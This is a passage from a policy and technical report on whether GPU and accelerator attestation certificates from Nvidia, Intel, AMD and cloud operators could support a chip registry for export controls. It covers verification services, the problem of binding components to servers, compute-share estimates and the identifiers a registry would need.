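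A regulator has to guard against the owner as well as outside attackers, so it can't rely on a result from the owner's machine, which the owner can edit. It can accept an NRAS token from the owner, who can't forge Nvidia's signature, but it then has to trust Nvidia's judgment. The regulator could instead obtain the GPU's report and certificates and run the local checks on a government machine. It would still have to trust Nvidia's root and reference values, but not NRAS.

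Local verification also normally involves Nvidia, because the verifier gets reference values and revocation answers from it over the internet. Each revocation (OCSP) query contains the certificate's identifier, so Nvidia can probably tell which GPU somebody is checking. Intel's cached certificates, by contrast, let a data centre verify a CPU without telling Intel. When somebody uses NRAS, Nvidia says it collects their IP address and the certificates that uniquely identify the GPU. It promises to delete this data once it no longer needs it to run, secure and troubleshoot the service, so a regulator may not find a permanent record there.

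An inspector at a sealed facility could carry the signed report and certificates outside and finish the check there, so the facility wouldn't need a connection to Nvidia.

A change in the verifier's rules can cause a GPU that previously passed to fail, even if its hardware and software stay the same. Nvidia puts the certificates of reference files for pre-release drivers on *hold*, a temporary form of revocation. According to Nvidia's *Releases*, NRAS accepted such drivers until December 2024, and has since accepted them only if the customer asks it to.

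### What NRAS returns

NRAS returns one token with an overall result and another for each device. The tokens contain statements called *claims*, which Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists for three versions of the format. The table groups the claims and shows which could help a regulator tell GPUs apart.

| Claims | Can they identify one GPU? |
|---|---|
| Universal entity ID (ueid) | Yes |
| GPU UUID, another device ID (version 1 only) | Yes |
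| The GPU's connections to NVSwitches (version 3, optional) | Possibly, since Nvidia describes the connection IDs as unique |
| Hardware model and firmware maker | No |
| Driver and VBIOS versions | No |
| Whether secure boot and debugging are on | No |
| Certificate expiry and revocation status | No |
| Whether the report's signature, nonce and firmware hash are correct | No |
| Whether the reference files are valid and the measurements match | No |
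| The nonce itself | No, because it belongs to the request |

The ueid distinguishes one GPU from another, a function missing from Nvidia's summary of GPU attestation. In Intel's sample, the two B200s have the same model, driver, VBIOS and nonce, and differ only in their ueids, which are both 48-digit numbers.

Customers can easily ignore the ueid. Intel recommends that a customer's policy mainly check the overall result, which is a single true or false. The list of claims doesn't include a check for duplicate ueids, so an overall "true" for eight reports doesn't necessarily show that there are eight GPUs. To confirm the number, an inspector would have to open each device's token and count the different ueids.

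### Intel's combined check

Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, can check a confidential virtual machine and up to eight Nvidia GPUs in one request. It verifies the CPU's evidence itself and forwards the GPUs' evidence to NRAS, which returns a signed token. Intel's service then checks the signature on that token and includes the GPU claims in its own token.

Intel verifies the CPU and NRAS verifies the GPU, so the customer doesn't get a second check of the GPU, even though Intel describes itself and NRAS as independent verifiers. If NRAS is unavailable, Intel returns no token, even for the CPU. Intel has added an optional local GPU verifier that doesn't send the evidence to NRAS, but it still needs Nvidia's reference values and revocation answers.

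The combined token also doesn't necessarily mean that the CPU and GPU are in the same server. Intel allows the GPU to be in a remote machine, as long as its driver runs there too.

### Changes in Blackwell and Rubin

NRAS has supported Blackwell since January 2025. Gu and colleagues think, based on the driver's code, that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell GPUs, a job the FSP does on the H100. They suspect that Nvidia is moving early security functions into SEC2. Customers should notice little difference, because a B200's claims are of the same kinds as an H100's. But Gu and colleagues reconstructed only the H100's certificate chain, so Blackwell's could be arranged differently.

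Blackwell also encrypts traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. H100s leave this traffic unencrypted when several work together in the mode Nvidia calls Protected PCIe. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, tested eight B200s with NVLink encryption on. Confidential-computing mode slowed running a language model by about 1–3% when they configured the software well, but it slowed training by 10–13%. If a regulator required this mode for large training runs, companies would probably object to the slowdown.

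A planned feature called *Trusted I/O* would have security software on the CPU's side verify the GPU's identity and measurements. The GPU would then get direct access to a confidential virtual machine's protected memory. At present, the virtual machine passes encrypted data to the GPU through a shared buffer. Linux added initial support for Trusted I/O in February 2026.

Rubin extends the protected area to a whole rack, and Nvidia describes the 72-GPU Vera Rubin NVL72 as the first system to do this. Attesting the rack requires checking separate evidence from each of its dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches.

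### The other parts of a rack

The switches that connect the GPUs are in drawers called *switch trays*. According to Nvidia, a switch tray for the GB200, a Blackwell system, has six identities. Five belong to *external roots of trust*, which are small security chips that each check the firmware of another component. Two are for the tray's two NVSwitches, and the other three are for the management controller, a reprogrammable chip, and the CPU's start-up firmware. The sixth is in a TPM, which measures how the tray's operating system starts.

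An external root of trust signs with its own key, so the certificate in this tray identifies the root-of-trust chip next to an NVSwitch, not the NVSwitch itself. That could change with Rubin, because Nvidia now lists its NVLink 6 switch chip among the devices with attestation.

An inspector can't query the external roots of trust directly, but can use a login from the owner to get their signed measurements from the tray's management controller. If the inspector doesn't supply a nonce through the tray's command line, the management controller generates one, and the owner could then replay an old answer. The management controller doesn't provide the TPM's quotes, but the inspector can get both the quotes and the measurements through the tray's operating system.

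Network devices are closer to the GPUs in design. Nvidia gives its ConnectX-9 network adapter a six-level chain:

| Levels | Where they come from |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Nvidia includes them in the device's firmware image |
| 4 | The factory writes it into protected memory |
| 5 | The adapter generates it at boot, with a hash of the hardware configuration and the first updatable firmware |
| 6 | The adapter generates it at boot, with a hash of the main firmware, and uses its key to sign measurements |

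A registry should record the ConnectX-9 adapter's level 4 certificate, because the adapter regenerates the certificates below it at every boot. Owners can add their own certificate chains to the adapter, but Nvidia's chain has a fixed slot. External roots of trust accept only Nvidia's attestation certificates.

BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor, has a chain with the same six levels. But according to Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, it follows a draft of the DICE attestation standard and stores its firmware hashes under an identifier officially assigned to another type of data. A verifier that strictly followed the official list of identifiers could misread the hashes. The reference values for network devices also have a separate three-level signing chain, so an inspector who checked everything in a rack would need several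 trusted roots.

All these certificates could help an inspector cross-check the GPUs, but only if the inspector knows that the parts belong together. Otherwise an owner could present GPUs from one rack and switches from another. The optional claim about a GPU's connections to NVSwitches might help, because the inspector could compare it with the switches' own evidence, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. In June, two Nvidia engineers presented their plans for rack-level attestation and fleet monitoring, and they still listed binding separate components together as an open challenge (Nertney and Gilson, 2026). They want to prevent an attacker from substituting a component or relaying another machine's answers.

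### A signing authority in each factory

Nvidia signs some device certificates at factories rather than at its headquarters. For the TPM keys in switch trays, an intermediate authority at headquarters certifies several provisioning authorities for each factory, and these sign the certificates of individual trays. The provisioner in the H100's chain probably has a similar role.

Nvidia's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists four such authorities for Vera Rubin switch trays, numbered 01, 02, 10 and 17, but doesn't match them to factories. An outsider could therefore tell that two trays have certificates from different authorities, but not where either tray was made.

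Separate authorities limit the damage if somebody steals a signing key. Suppose one authority has certified 10,000 trays when a thief copies its key. The thief can now certify a key stored on a laptop, and the certificate chain will lead to Nvidia's real root. If Nvidia revokes the authority, the thief's certificates stop working, but so do those of the 10,000 genuine trays. Trays certified by other authorities are unaffected. A verifier with a list of the 10,000 genuine certificates could instead keep accepting those and reject everything else the stolen key signed.

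## Identities issued by cloud operators

Nvidia signs the certificates for the GPUs and switches in its racks, but the largest cloud companies don't depend entirely on their suppliers' signatures. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each put security chips of their own design into their servers and run their own certificate authorities. This looks useful for chip governance, because a regulator who feared that somebody had stolen a chipmaker's signing key could check a second identity issued by the cloud company.

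The cloud companies built these chips to recognise their own hardware. McLellan (2018) reports in *Google's Titan* that Scott Johnson of Google asked the Hot Chips conference, "how do we even know it is our equipment?" Google can't inspect millions of servers by eye, and there had been stories of the NSA intercepting Cisco routers in transit and adding spyware. Microsoft similarly worries that somebody could tamper with the thousands of servers that join its Azure cloud every day, or with the thousands more that undergo maintenance.

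### Google's Titan

Titan is a small security chip that Google installs in servers, network equipment and other data-centre hardware. Google designed the chip's logic in-house to reduce the chance of a hidden backdoor, according to Savagaonkar and Porter's *Titan in depth* (2017).

Google's *Titan hardware chip* describes how each chip gets its identity, in a factory room with no people in it:

1. A machine connects the new chip to a *Scribe*, another Titan chip that runs the procedure.
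2. The new chip generates a random secret and burns it into its own fuses. The Scribe never learns the secret.
3. The new chip derives a key pair from the secret and puts the public key into a short file, the manifest.
4. The Scribe signs the manifest, and Google stores it in a registry.
5. When Google later installs the hardware, its systems look for the chip's public key in the registry.

The Scribe loses its signing key whenever it loses power, so a thief who carried it out of the room would not get the key.

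Google keeps a central list of its Titan chips, whereas TPM makers have no such list of TPMs. Google's list shows that a company can keep a large registry of device keys, at least for chips that it commissions and installs itself.

Titan sits between a processor and the memory that holds the processor's start-up firmware. It reads every byte of that firmware and keeps the processor switched off until the firmware's signature passes verification. Google's internal certificate authority also gives each machine a *credential*, made up of a key pair and a certificate. The credential is encrypted, and Titan decrypts it only if the machine has started the approved software. Without the credential, a machine can't exchange traffic with the rest of Google's production network.

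Google's own systems do all of this checking. Customers see different evidence, because Google's attestation service for confidential virtual machines relies on endorsements from the hardware vendors. Someone checking an AMD-based machine therefore relies on AMD's root, not the Titan registry.

### OpenTitan

OpenTitan is an open-source security chip that Google developed with outside partners. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) announced that the manufacturer Nuvoton had started making it. *Open Root of Trust as De Facto Standard* (2026) reports that it now ships in Chromebooks, with Google's data centres to follow.

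OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* specifies two identities for each chip. The chip's maker certifies the *creator identity*, which covers the hardware and the first two stages of firmware. Whenever the chip changes owners, it generates a new *owner identity* and signs a certificate for that identity with the creator key. The owner can also certify the owner identity under its own root. Outsiders can verify the chip if either the maker or the owner gives them its root certificate.

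An owner that uses its own root has to record which owner identity belongs to which creator identity. Otherwise, if the maker revoked a chip's creator certificate, the owner wouldn't know which of its own certificates to revoke.

Resale is also a problem because some firmware updates can invalidate the creator identity. Without a shared registry, a buyer then has to trust whatever certificate the seller provides. A market in used accelerators would need such a registry too if their identities could change after sale.

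### Amazon's Nitro

*The components of the Nitro System*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes two components that control how a server starts. The *Nitro Controller* is a card that starts before the rest of the server and checks the firmware. The *Nitro Security Chip* sits on the main board and holds the CPUs in reset until the controller has finished. The controller keeps the system's firmware on an encrypted drive, and a TPM helps protect the drive's key. If the controller's own start-up code has changed, the remaining data stays encrypted and AWS takes the server out of service.

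AWS gives outsiders more to verify than Google does with Titan. A customer can run software in a *Nitro Enclave*, an isolated virtual machine, and request a signed attestation document. Anyone can download the AWS root certificate and check the document without contacting AWS. According to AWS's *Verifying the root of trust*, the document contains hashes of the enclave's software and of the ID of the virtual machine that launched the enclave, and it can include the customer's nonce. AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* describes a similar document for ordinary virtual machines.

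These documents are meant to show a customer what software is running. They include an ID for the copy of the hypervisor that issued them, but no field lists the server's CPUs or GPUs. AWS also tells verifiers to turn off revocation lists when they check the certificates. That does little harm if the certificates expire quickly, but it means a verifier gets no warning of a stolen key before the certificate expires.

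On AMD servers, AWS uses AMD's provider certificate (VLEK), which doesn't identify a specific chip, according to enclaive, a confidential-computing company. A regulator would therefore learn little about which chips AWS owns from the evidence AWS gives its customers.

### Microsoft's Cerberus and later chips

Each of Microsoft's Cerberus security chips holds a unique key, with a certificate chain that leads to a Microsoft certificate authority. Microsoft's *Project Cerberus* explains that the chip compares the firmware of the server, its management controller and its peripherals with a list of authorised versions. An internal service then decides whether the server may join Azure. According to Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation*, if a server fails this check, the rest of Azure stops communicating with it until staff have investigated.

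Microsoft has since moved more of this protection into other chips. It worked with Nuvoton to design a management controller with a root of trust on the same chip, partly because Microsoft now wants protection against administrators with physical access to the hardware. Every new Azure server since 2025 also has an Azure Integrated HSM, a chip that stores customers' encryption keys, according to Kelly's *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (2025).

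Microsoft, like Google, checks a server's own security chip internally, while its service for customers can verify AMD's reports. Microsoft's *Enforcing trust and transparency* makes a broader claim for the Integrated HSM, that "customers and regulators" can cryptographically validate that approved hardware and firmware are in place. Microsoft has published the firmware and an outside audit, so a regulator can study the design. But the announcement doesn't explain how a regulator would get a signed report from a particular server, or whose root would authenticate it.

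### Which accelerators are in the server

A security chip on a server's main board identifies itself and can report the firmware that the server started, but it doesn't automatically identify which accelerators are plugged in.

Suppose a company has two servers, A and B, which should each hold eight accelerators. It secretly sells the eight from B. An inspector visits A on Monday and finds accelerators 1 to 8. That night the company moves them to B, which the inspector visits on Tuesday. What the inspector concludes depends on the check:

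| What the inspector checks | Server A, Monday | Server B, Tuesday | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board chip | Correct | Correct | Both servers are there |
| The board chip, and whether the accelerators are genuine | Eight genuine | Eight genuine | There are 16 accelerators |
| The board chip, and each accelerator's key against a record | 1 to 8, as recorded | 1 to 8, but the record says 9 to 16 | Eight accelerators are missing |

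Matching each accelerator to the right server is the *binding problem*. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* describes how Google handles it for machines with several roots of trust. Google signs a *policy* for each machine. The policy lists every root of trust the machine should contain, with its unique identity, root certificate, expected firmware and location. The verifier sends each root of trust a nonce and compares the responses with the policy. When Google replaces a part, it issues a new policy and revokes the old one.

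An accelerator appears in such a policy only if it has its own root of trust. In that case, the policy is almost exactly what an inspector would want, because it records which chips belong together and is updated after repairs. Google finds that bugs in software updates cause most failed checks, so false alarms would be a drawback, as they are for online games.

The policy also does not verify where a machine physically is. The management controller collects the signed answers and passes them on, and the locations come from Google's own records of what it installed. If someone moved an accelerator to another building and forwarded its nonce there, the signature would still be valid. Google has little reason to do this, but a company hiding a sale would have a reason to. Nvidia's engineers still regard binding as unsolved.

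Google considers the risk that attackers could tap or alter the wires between a board-level chip and the CPU beside it to steal the machine's credential. It addresses this risk by putting a root of trust inside each chip package. Google's current design uses both Caliptra inside the packages and Titan on the board.

### The owner's certificate and the vendor's key

An operator can also identify an accelerator without adding a chip. The Open Compute Project's draft specification for device identity provisioning lets the owner issue its own certificate for a key already inside the device. One advantage is that an operator with hardware from many suppliers can then check all of it against a single root.

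Take the accelerator from the toy example, with the private key 7 and the public key (33, 3). The chipmaker has already certified (33, 3), and now a data-centre operator wants to do the same:

1. The operator sends the accelerator a nonce and names the key that it wants to certify.
2. The accelerator returns a certificate signing request for (33, 3), inside an *envelope* that it signs with an attestation key the chipmaker's chain already covers. The envelope also contains the nonce and lists what the key depends on, such as firmware or bits that the owner burned into fuses.
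3. The operator checks the envelope's signature and follows its certificates to the chipmaker's root.
4. The operator signs a certificate for (33, 3) under its own root and loads it onto the accelerator.
5. A later verifier asks for either the chipmaker's or the operator's certificate, and the accelerator sends that one with its answer.

The envelope addresses a weakness in *SPDM*, the industry protocol a host uses to request a component's certificates and signed measurements. An ordinary SPDM signing request is signed only with the key it asks to have certified, so an attacker could substitute their own request, as they could on Caliptra's production line.

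The draft's sections on finding a device's keys and on confidential computing are still blank, and it leaves revocation to other standards.

The operator relies on the chipmaker's certificate chain in step 3 but not afterwards, so the operator's own certificate is partly independent of the chipmaker's. If a thief steals the chipmaker's signing key a year later and certifies a fake accelerator, a verifier who accepts only the operator's root will reject it.

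The key isn't independent, however. For the nonce 4, the accelerator answers 16 whichever certificate it sends. A thief who extracts the 7 can also answer 16, and can attach either certificate. The table compares the two certificates in several cases:

| What goes wrong | Chipmaker's certificate | Operator's certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the chipmaker's signing key before the operator certifies its devices | Fakes pass | The operator may certify a fake |
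| Someone steals the chipmaker's signing key afterwards | Fakes pass | Still reliable |
| Someone steals the operator's signing key | Still reliable | Fakes pass |
| Someone reads the chip's fused secret before delivery | The thief can impersonate the chip | Still reliable if the key also depends on bits the operator burned later |
| Someone extracts the certified key itself | The thief can impersonate the chip | The thief can impersonate the chip |
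| The chipmaker built in a way to read the keys | Unreliable | Unreliable |

Even if the operator burns its own bits into the chip, the vendor designed the silicon that combines them with the chip's secret, so a backdoor in that silicon could expose the result.

Titan's key doesn't depend on the company that made the GPU, but it identifies the Titan chip, and would still do so if the chip were mounted next to a GPU. For accelerators bought from Nvidia or AMD, these mechanisms can give an operator an independent key or a certificate that names the accelerator, but not both at once. An operator that designs its own accelerators avoids this trade-off because it is the chipmaker.

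### A second anchor for regulators

Operator identities would make some frauds much harder, which is the best argument for using them. If someone stole an Nvidia factory's signing key and certified 50 fake GPUs, none would appear in an honest operator's records, so a regulator who required certificates from both the chipmaker and the operator would reject them.

A chipmaker knows who bought a GPU, but an operator can also record which server it is in today, using a policy like Google's. The operator has a commercial reason to keep this record accurate, because it doesn't want to send customers' data to the wrong machine. Rama (2024) also reports that an outside security firm, NCC Group, reviewed Nitro's design.

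The operator may be the company under inspection, and its signature doesn't protect against its own fraud. An operator that had secretly sold 500 GPUs could mark them as scrapped, or certify 500 keys stored on a laptop to take their place. An inspector who also demanded the chipmaker's certificates would catch the laptop keys, but that check would rely entirely on the chipmaker's root. The operator's signature does help against fraud at the chipmaker or in the supply chain.

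Huawei Cloud signs attestation documents under its own published root, much as AWS does. No American official would accept Huawei's signature as independent evidence about Huawei's servers. The technical argument for accepting AWS's signature about its own servers is no better, although the official might have other reasons to trust AWS.

In *Move fast, make shit*, deeglaze points out that cloud providers still control where jobs run, so a provider could send a chosen customer to a machine whose secrets it had already extracted. An inspector who rented virtual machines to sample a fleet would have the same problem, because the operator could direct every request to the servers it wanted to show.

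Titan, Nitro and Cerberus also protect only the fleets of three American companies, and a smuggled GPU may well end up with a buyer who has no such system.

I think operator records are still worth having as declarations, though not as proof. A regulator could require an operator to sign a list of the accelerator keys in each server and submit it on a fixed date. The operator couldn't change that list later without detection, and inspectors could check it against the chipmaker's certificates and sales records. The Open Compute Project's draft allows several parties to certify the same device, so a regulator could also certify each accelerator under its own root before export. The check would no longer depend on the operator's signature, but the regulator would still be relying on a key inside the chipmaker's silicon.

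## Which AI accelerators carry a signed identity

A regulator can certify an accelerator under the regulator's own root only if the accelerator has a device key. The case for reusing the existing certificate chains depends first on the governed chips having such keys and certificates. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs have them, but there is much less evidence that most other accelerators do. Even a GPU with a certificate may not be able to use it during normal work.

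### Four grades of evidence

An accelerator's identity falls into one of four grades:

- *Public*: the maker documents the identity, and somebody other than the maker or owner can check it.
- *Private*: the maker documents the identity, but only the maker or owner can check it.
- *Claimed*: the maker says that the chip has an identity but publishes no documentation.
- *None found*: a search turns up neither documentation nor a claim.

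Where this report says "none found", the chip may still have a device key that its maker uses internally and never mentions. Ruling that out would require a statement from the maker or an examination of the chip.

Hopper and Blackwell get the public grade because outsiders already check them. Intel says its verification service supports the H100 and the B200. The AI company Confident Security announced free software that collects evidence from both generations (Sam, *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch Confidential Computing*). That software sends the evidence to Nvidia's own attestation service, NRAS, so a public grade doesn't mean the check is independent of Nvidia.

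Rubin probably belongs in the same grade. Nvidia says that NRAS verifies it, but neither Intel nor Confident Security lists it yet.

A chip is ungraded in the table if the known evidence is about something other than the accelerator itself, such as the server's CPU or a plan for future chips. An ungraded chip could belong in any of the four grades.

| Accelerator | Grade | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
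| Nvidia Hopper | Public | Intel and Sam describe outside checks of the H100 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | Public | Intel and Sam describe outside checks |
| Nvidia Rubin | Probably public | Nvidia documents attestation through NRAS |
| Nvidia Ampere | Ungraded | Nvidia brought confidential computing to GPUs one generation later |
| Nvidia consumer GPUs | Ungraded | Nvidia describes attestation for data-centre GPUs |
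| AMD Instinct | Ungraded | AMD's SEV-SNP certificates identify its EPYC CPUs |
| Intel Gaudi | Ungraded | Intel's PCK certificates identify its server CPUs |
| Google TPU | Ungraded | Google planned to put Caliptra in its own chips but didn't name the TPU |
| Amazon Trainium | Ungraded | AWS's attestation documents have no field for accelerators |
| Microsoft Maia | Ungraded | CHIPS Alliance reports a plan to put Caliptra in Microsoft's cloud chips |
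| Huawei Ascend and other Chinese accelerators | Ungraded | Huawei Cloud signs attestation documents, but for its cloud service |
| Cerebras and similar | Ungraded | – |

Google's and Microsoft's chips may well have more than the table shows. Both companies helped found Caliptra and run their own certificate authorities, so the TPU or Maia could plausibly carry a private identity. A regulator could make little use of it until the company let outsiders check it.

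### Attestation in ordinary operation

The outside checks of Hopper GPUs were built for confidential computing, where the owner sets up the machine so that a customer can verify it. A regulator would prefer a check that runs in the background on any GPU, whatever its workload.

Nvidia now offers something close to this in *Fleet Intelligence*, a free service that lets an operator monitor its GPUs across all its sites. The service is mainly meant to catch overheating, faulty memory and idle machines, but it also checks the GPUs' integrity, once a day or on demand. A small program on the server, the *agent*, collects a signed report from the GPU and sends it to NRAS, and the result appears on the operator's dashboard.

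Nvidia's *RPM Installation* and *DEB Installation*, which are guides for setting up the agent on different families of Linux systems, limit this check to "Blackwell and newer GPUs" on machines that are not in confidential-computing mode. The agent also monitors Hopper GPUs, but without attestation.

The agent's open-source code is less helpful on this point. The directory listing for version 0.3.4, which Nvidia (2026) published in March, shows a GPU attestation component but not which GPU generations it covers. Someone who read only the listing could easily conclude that the check works on every GPU the agent monitors.

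That would be a bigger mistake now than at launch, because Nvidia has since extended the service to older chips. According to the release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*, version 1.4 added Ampere and Ada Lovelace data-centre GPUs, which the service had previously rejected.

| Nvidia generation | Example | Attestation for confidential computing | Fleet monitoring | Fleet attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
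| Ampere | A100 | Not listed | Yes | No |
| Ada Lovelace | L40S | Not listed | Yes | No |
| Hopper | H100 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | B200 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rubin | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A Blackwell GPU can therefore prove itself in either mode. For a Hopper GPU, Nvidia documents only the route through confidential computing.

Nvidia doesn't explain the limit. Hopper's hardware or permanent start-up code might be unable to sign a report outside confidential-computing mode, in which case no update will help. But if Nvidia just decided that supporting an older generation wasn't worth the work, it could extend the check to millions of existing GPUs with new software. Nvidia could easily say which is true, and a government considering a rule for Hopper should ask before drafting it.

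### What a signed inventory is worth

Since version 1.5, Nvidia has also let operators request an inventory report as a PDF signed with an Nvidia certificate. An operator could give the report to a regulator as proof of what it owns, and the report would look equally official whichever generation of chips it listed.

The signature shows that the report came from Nvidia's service and that nobody has edited it since, but not that the data the agent sent to the service was accurate. The agent runs on the owner's machine and its code is public, so an owner could write a version that reports 100 nonexistent H100s. Nvidia's service would have no attestation to check them against, and would include them in the signed report unless it detected the fraud some other way. Faking 100 B200s would be much harder, because each needs a valid signature from a device key.

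Software-compiled inventories can also be wrong when nobody is cheating. Version 1.3 of the service fixed a display bug that showed duplicate serial numbers for GB200 GPUs. A regulator who counted distinct serial numbers before the fix would have found fewer GPUs than the operator had, and might have opened an investigation.

### How much of the world's AI compute is covered

No public source gives the share of AI chips with a signed identity, but sales estimates allow a rough calculation. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, estimates how many chips of each model the main designers have sold since 2022. It also converts these counts into *H100-equivalents*, which its *AI Chip Sales* defines by how many 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, compared with an H100. Google's TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100s, and the H20, a weakened Hopper model that Nvidia made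 for China, counts as 0.15.

The table adds up Epoch AI's median estimates, which run to about October 2025 for Nvidia and Google, September for AMD, and December for Amazon and Huawei. It includes one correction recorded in Epoch AI's *Changelog*. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed a figure.

| Group | Chips (millions) | Compute (million H100-equivalents) |
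|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2.54 | 6.41 |
| Nvidia Hopper, including China models | 5.92 | 4.65 |
| Nvidia Ampere | 1.02 | 0.32 |
| Google TPU | 5.66 | 3.10 |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 2.40 | 1.14 |
| AMD Instinct | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Huawei Ascend | 1.25 | 0.71 |
| Total (before rounding) | 19.58 | 17.34 |

Hopper and Blackwell are the only public-grade chips in the table. Their share of the compute is

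(6.41 + 4.65) / 17.34 ≈ 64%

and Blackwell alone, the part that Nvidia's fleet service can attest, makes up 6.41 / 17.34 ≈ 37%. Without the Trainium correction the two figures would be 61% and 35%.

The shares are considerably lower when measured by number of chips. Hopper and Blackwell account for (2.54 + 5.92) / 19.58 ≈ 43% of the chips, and Blackwell alone for 13%. The difference comes mostly from Google and Amazon, which have made millions of fairly weak chips. A regulator worried about large training runs would care more about the share of compute, but a registry needs an entry for every chip, so the share of chips better indicates how much work it would take to build one.

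### How far to trust the estimate

Epoch AI gives 90% intervals for most of its figures, typically extending by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. If every Hopper and Blackwell figure were at the bottom of its interval and everything else were 1.5 times as large as estimated, both groups would have 9.4 million H100-equivalents, and the public-grade share would be 50%. If all the errors went the other way, the share would be 13.0 / (13.0 + 4.2) ≈ 76%. Errors this lopsided are unlikely, so the true share is probably between 60% and 70%.

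Nvidia's own figures provide a partial check. Epoch AI's *Methodology* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put shipments outside China at 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs. Using Huang's figures raises the public-grade share from 64% to 65% and Blackwell's share from 37% to 42%.

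Epoch AI's totals omit some ungraded or untested chips, and including them would lower the estimated share. Epoch AI leaves out gaming GPUs, counts sales of Nvidia's L40 as zero, and excludes the chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves, though it thinks these are few compared with Google's and Amazon's. The totals still include retired chips, which probably makes little difference because sales have grown so fast.

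The ungraded chips add much more doubt than any of this. There is good evidence of a public identity for 64% of compute, and that share would rise to about 82% if Google documented one for every TPU.

A regulator would most like to know how many Hopper GPUs run in confidential-computing mode and how many Blackwell GPUs belong to operators who have installed the fleet agent. Neither figure is available, and sales data can't provide either one. With both, a regulator could estimate how many chips do identify themselves, not just how many are capable of it.

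The estimate is also about a year old, and the market changes quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at about 2 million H100-equivalents, nearly two-thirds of all the TPU compute in the table. But according to Epoch AI, the total compute sold each quarter has also grown, by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Its table has 3.9 million H100-equivalents for the third quarter of 2025, so the same quarter of 2026 should have had roughly 9.7 million. TPUs would then be about a fifth of new compute in both years, which suggests that they haven't lowered the public-grade share by much. Blackwell's share of the total has almost certainly risen, because Hopper sales were already small by late 2025.

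### Export controls and treaties need different chips

Google and Amazon have mostly kept their accelerators in their own data centres, while Nvidia and AMD sell theirs to any permitted buyer. Diversion is mainly a problem with chips that are sold, so an export regulator might reasonably ignore the TPU and Trainium rows. In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia and AMD together sold 12.40 million H100-equivalents, 89% of them Hopper and Blackwell. That share is the most favourable number for the premise, but it will become less relevant if Google sells many TPUs to outside customers. Epoch AI expects those sales to begin in 2026.

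A treaty that limited everyone's compute would have to cover Google's TPUs and Huawei's chips. Nvidia's China models and Huawei's Ascend chips together come to about 1.09 million H100-equivalents, of which Hopper accounts for 31% and Blackwell for none. These figures leave out smuggled GPUs and smaller Chinese chipmakers, but a verification system that recognised only Nvidia's certificates would still miss most of the computing power in the chips that China makes or has bought openly.

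### Chips that have already been exported

Before October 2025, Nvidia sold about 1.73 million chips designed for the Chinese market, according to Epoch AI's median estimates: 1.50 million H20s, 0.12 million H800s and 0.12 million A800s (the sum differs slightly because of rounding). The A800 uses Nvidia's Ampere architecture, and the other two use Hopper. Nvidia's fleet service can't attest any of them.

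The next large batch may have the same problem, since it would consist of H200s, which are also Hopper GPUs. Epoch AI describes a January 2026 rule that allows H200 exports to China, up to half the number sold in the United States, and cites a Bloomberg report that shipments could reach 1 million. If the Commerce Department made daily fleet attestation a condition of those sales, buyers could not comply using the software as Nvidia documents it.

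An H200 could presumably still be put into confidential-computing mode for an occasional inspection. That would interrupt the GPU's work and require the owner's cooperation, but it might be acceptable for inspections twice a year. The inspector should test this on each model first. Intel and Confident Security name the H100, not the H20, H800 or H200, and belonging to the same generation is not enough evidence to base a licence condition on. This uncertainty hardly affects the worldwide estimate, since the H20 and H800 contribute 2% of the compute, but it applies to nearly every Hopper GPU that Nvidia has legally sold in China.

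Nvidia burns a device key into the H100's fuses during manufacture. If the A800 left the factory without an equivalent key, new software can't give it one that is equally hard to copy, so a regulator would have to track A800s with paperwork and site visits.

Old chips' share of total AI compute shrinks fairly quickly. If the compute sold each quarter keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, chips sold more than two years ago make up only 1 / 2.5² = 16% of the total. A rule requiring only new chips to support attestation in ordinary operation would therefore cover most of the world's AI compute within about two years, provided all the major designers had to follow it and governments stopped licensing exports of older models that can't comply.

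## What the certificates record and what a chip registry needs

Suppose a regulator writes down an accelerator's identity on the day of export and wants to match it to the same chip five years later. That works only if the certificate names one physical chip and goes on naming it, which is the second premise behind reusing the existing chains. The five main kinds of certificate differ a lot in what they name:

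| Certificate | What it identifies | Does the identifier survive a firmware update? | Does it state the model? | Who can read the identifier? | Can outsiders list all the certificates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM endorsement | One TPM | Yes, except for firmware-limited keys | The TPM's model, not the server's | Software on the machine, and anyone who receives the certificate | No |
| Intel PCK | One processor, or a platform with several | Yes (the PPID) | The type of platform | Any trust domain on the server, and anyone who receives the certificate | No known way |
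| AMD VCEK | One CPU | Yes (the hardware ID) | Product line and silicon revision | Anyone who receives the certificate | No |
| AMD VLEK | One cloud provider | Yes (the provider ID) | Product line and silicon revision | Anyone who receives the certificate | No known way |
| Nvidia device identity | One GPU | Yes (the device identity key) | Yes, in the certificate chain | Anyone who receives the GPU's certificates | No known way |

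Device certificates identify individual chips fairly well for the hardware that export controls mostly cover. Nvidia certifies each H100 separately, and firmware updates don't change the device identity key in its fuses. AMD's VCEK certificates identify individual CPUs equally well. The other certificates identify a TPM, a set of keys that several processors may share, or a whole company.

A registry should index CPUs by the PPID or the hardware ID, because the CPUs' keys and certificates change with security updates. It can index Nvidia GPUs by the public half of the device identity key.

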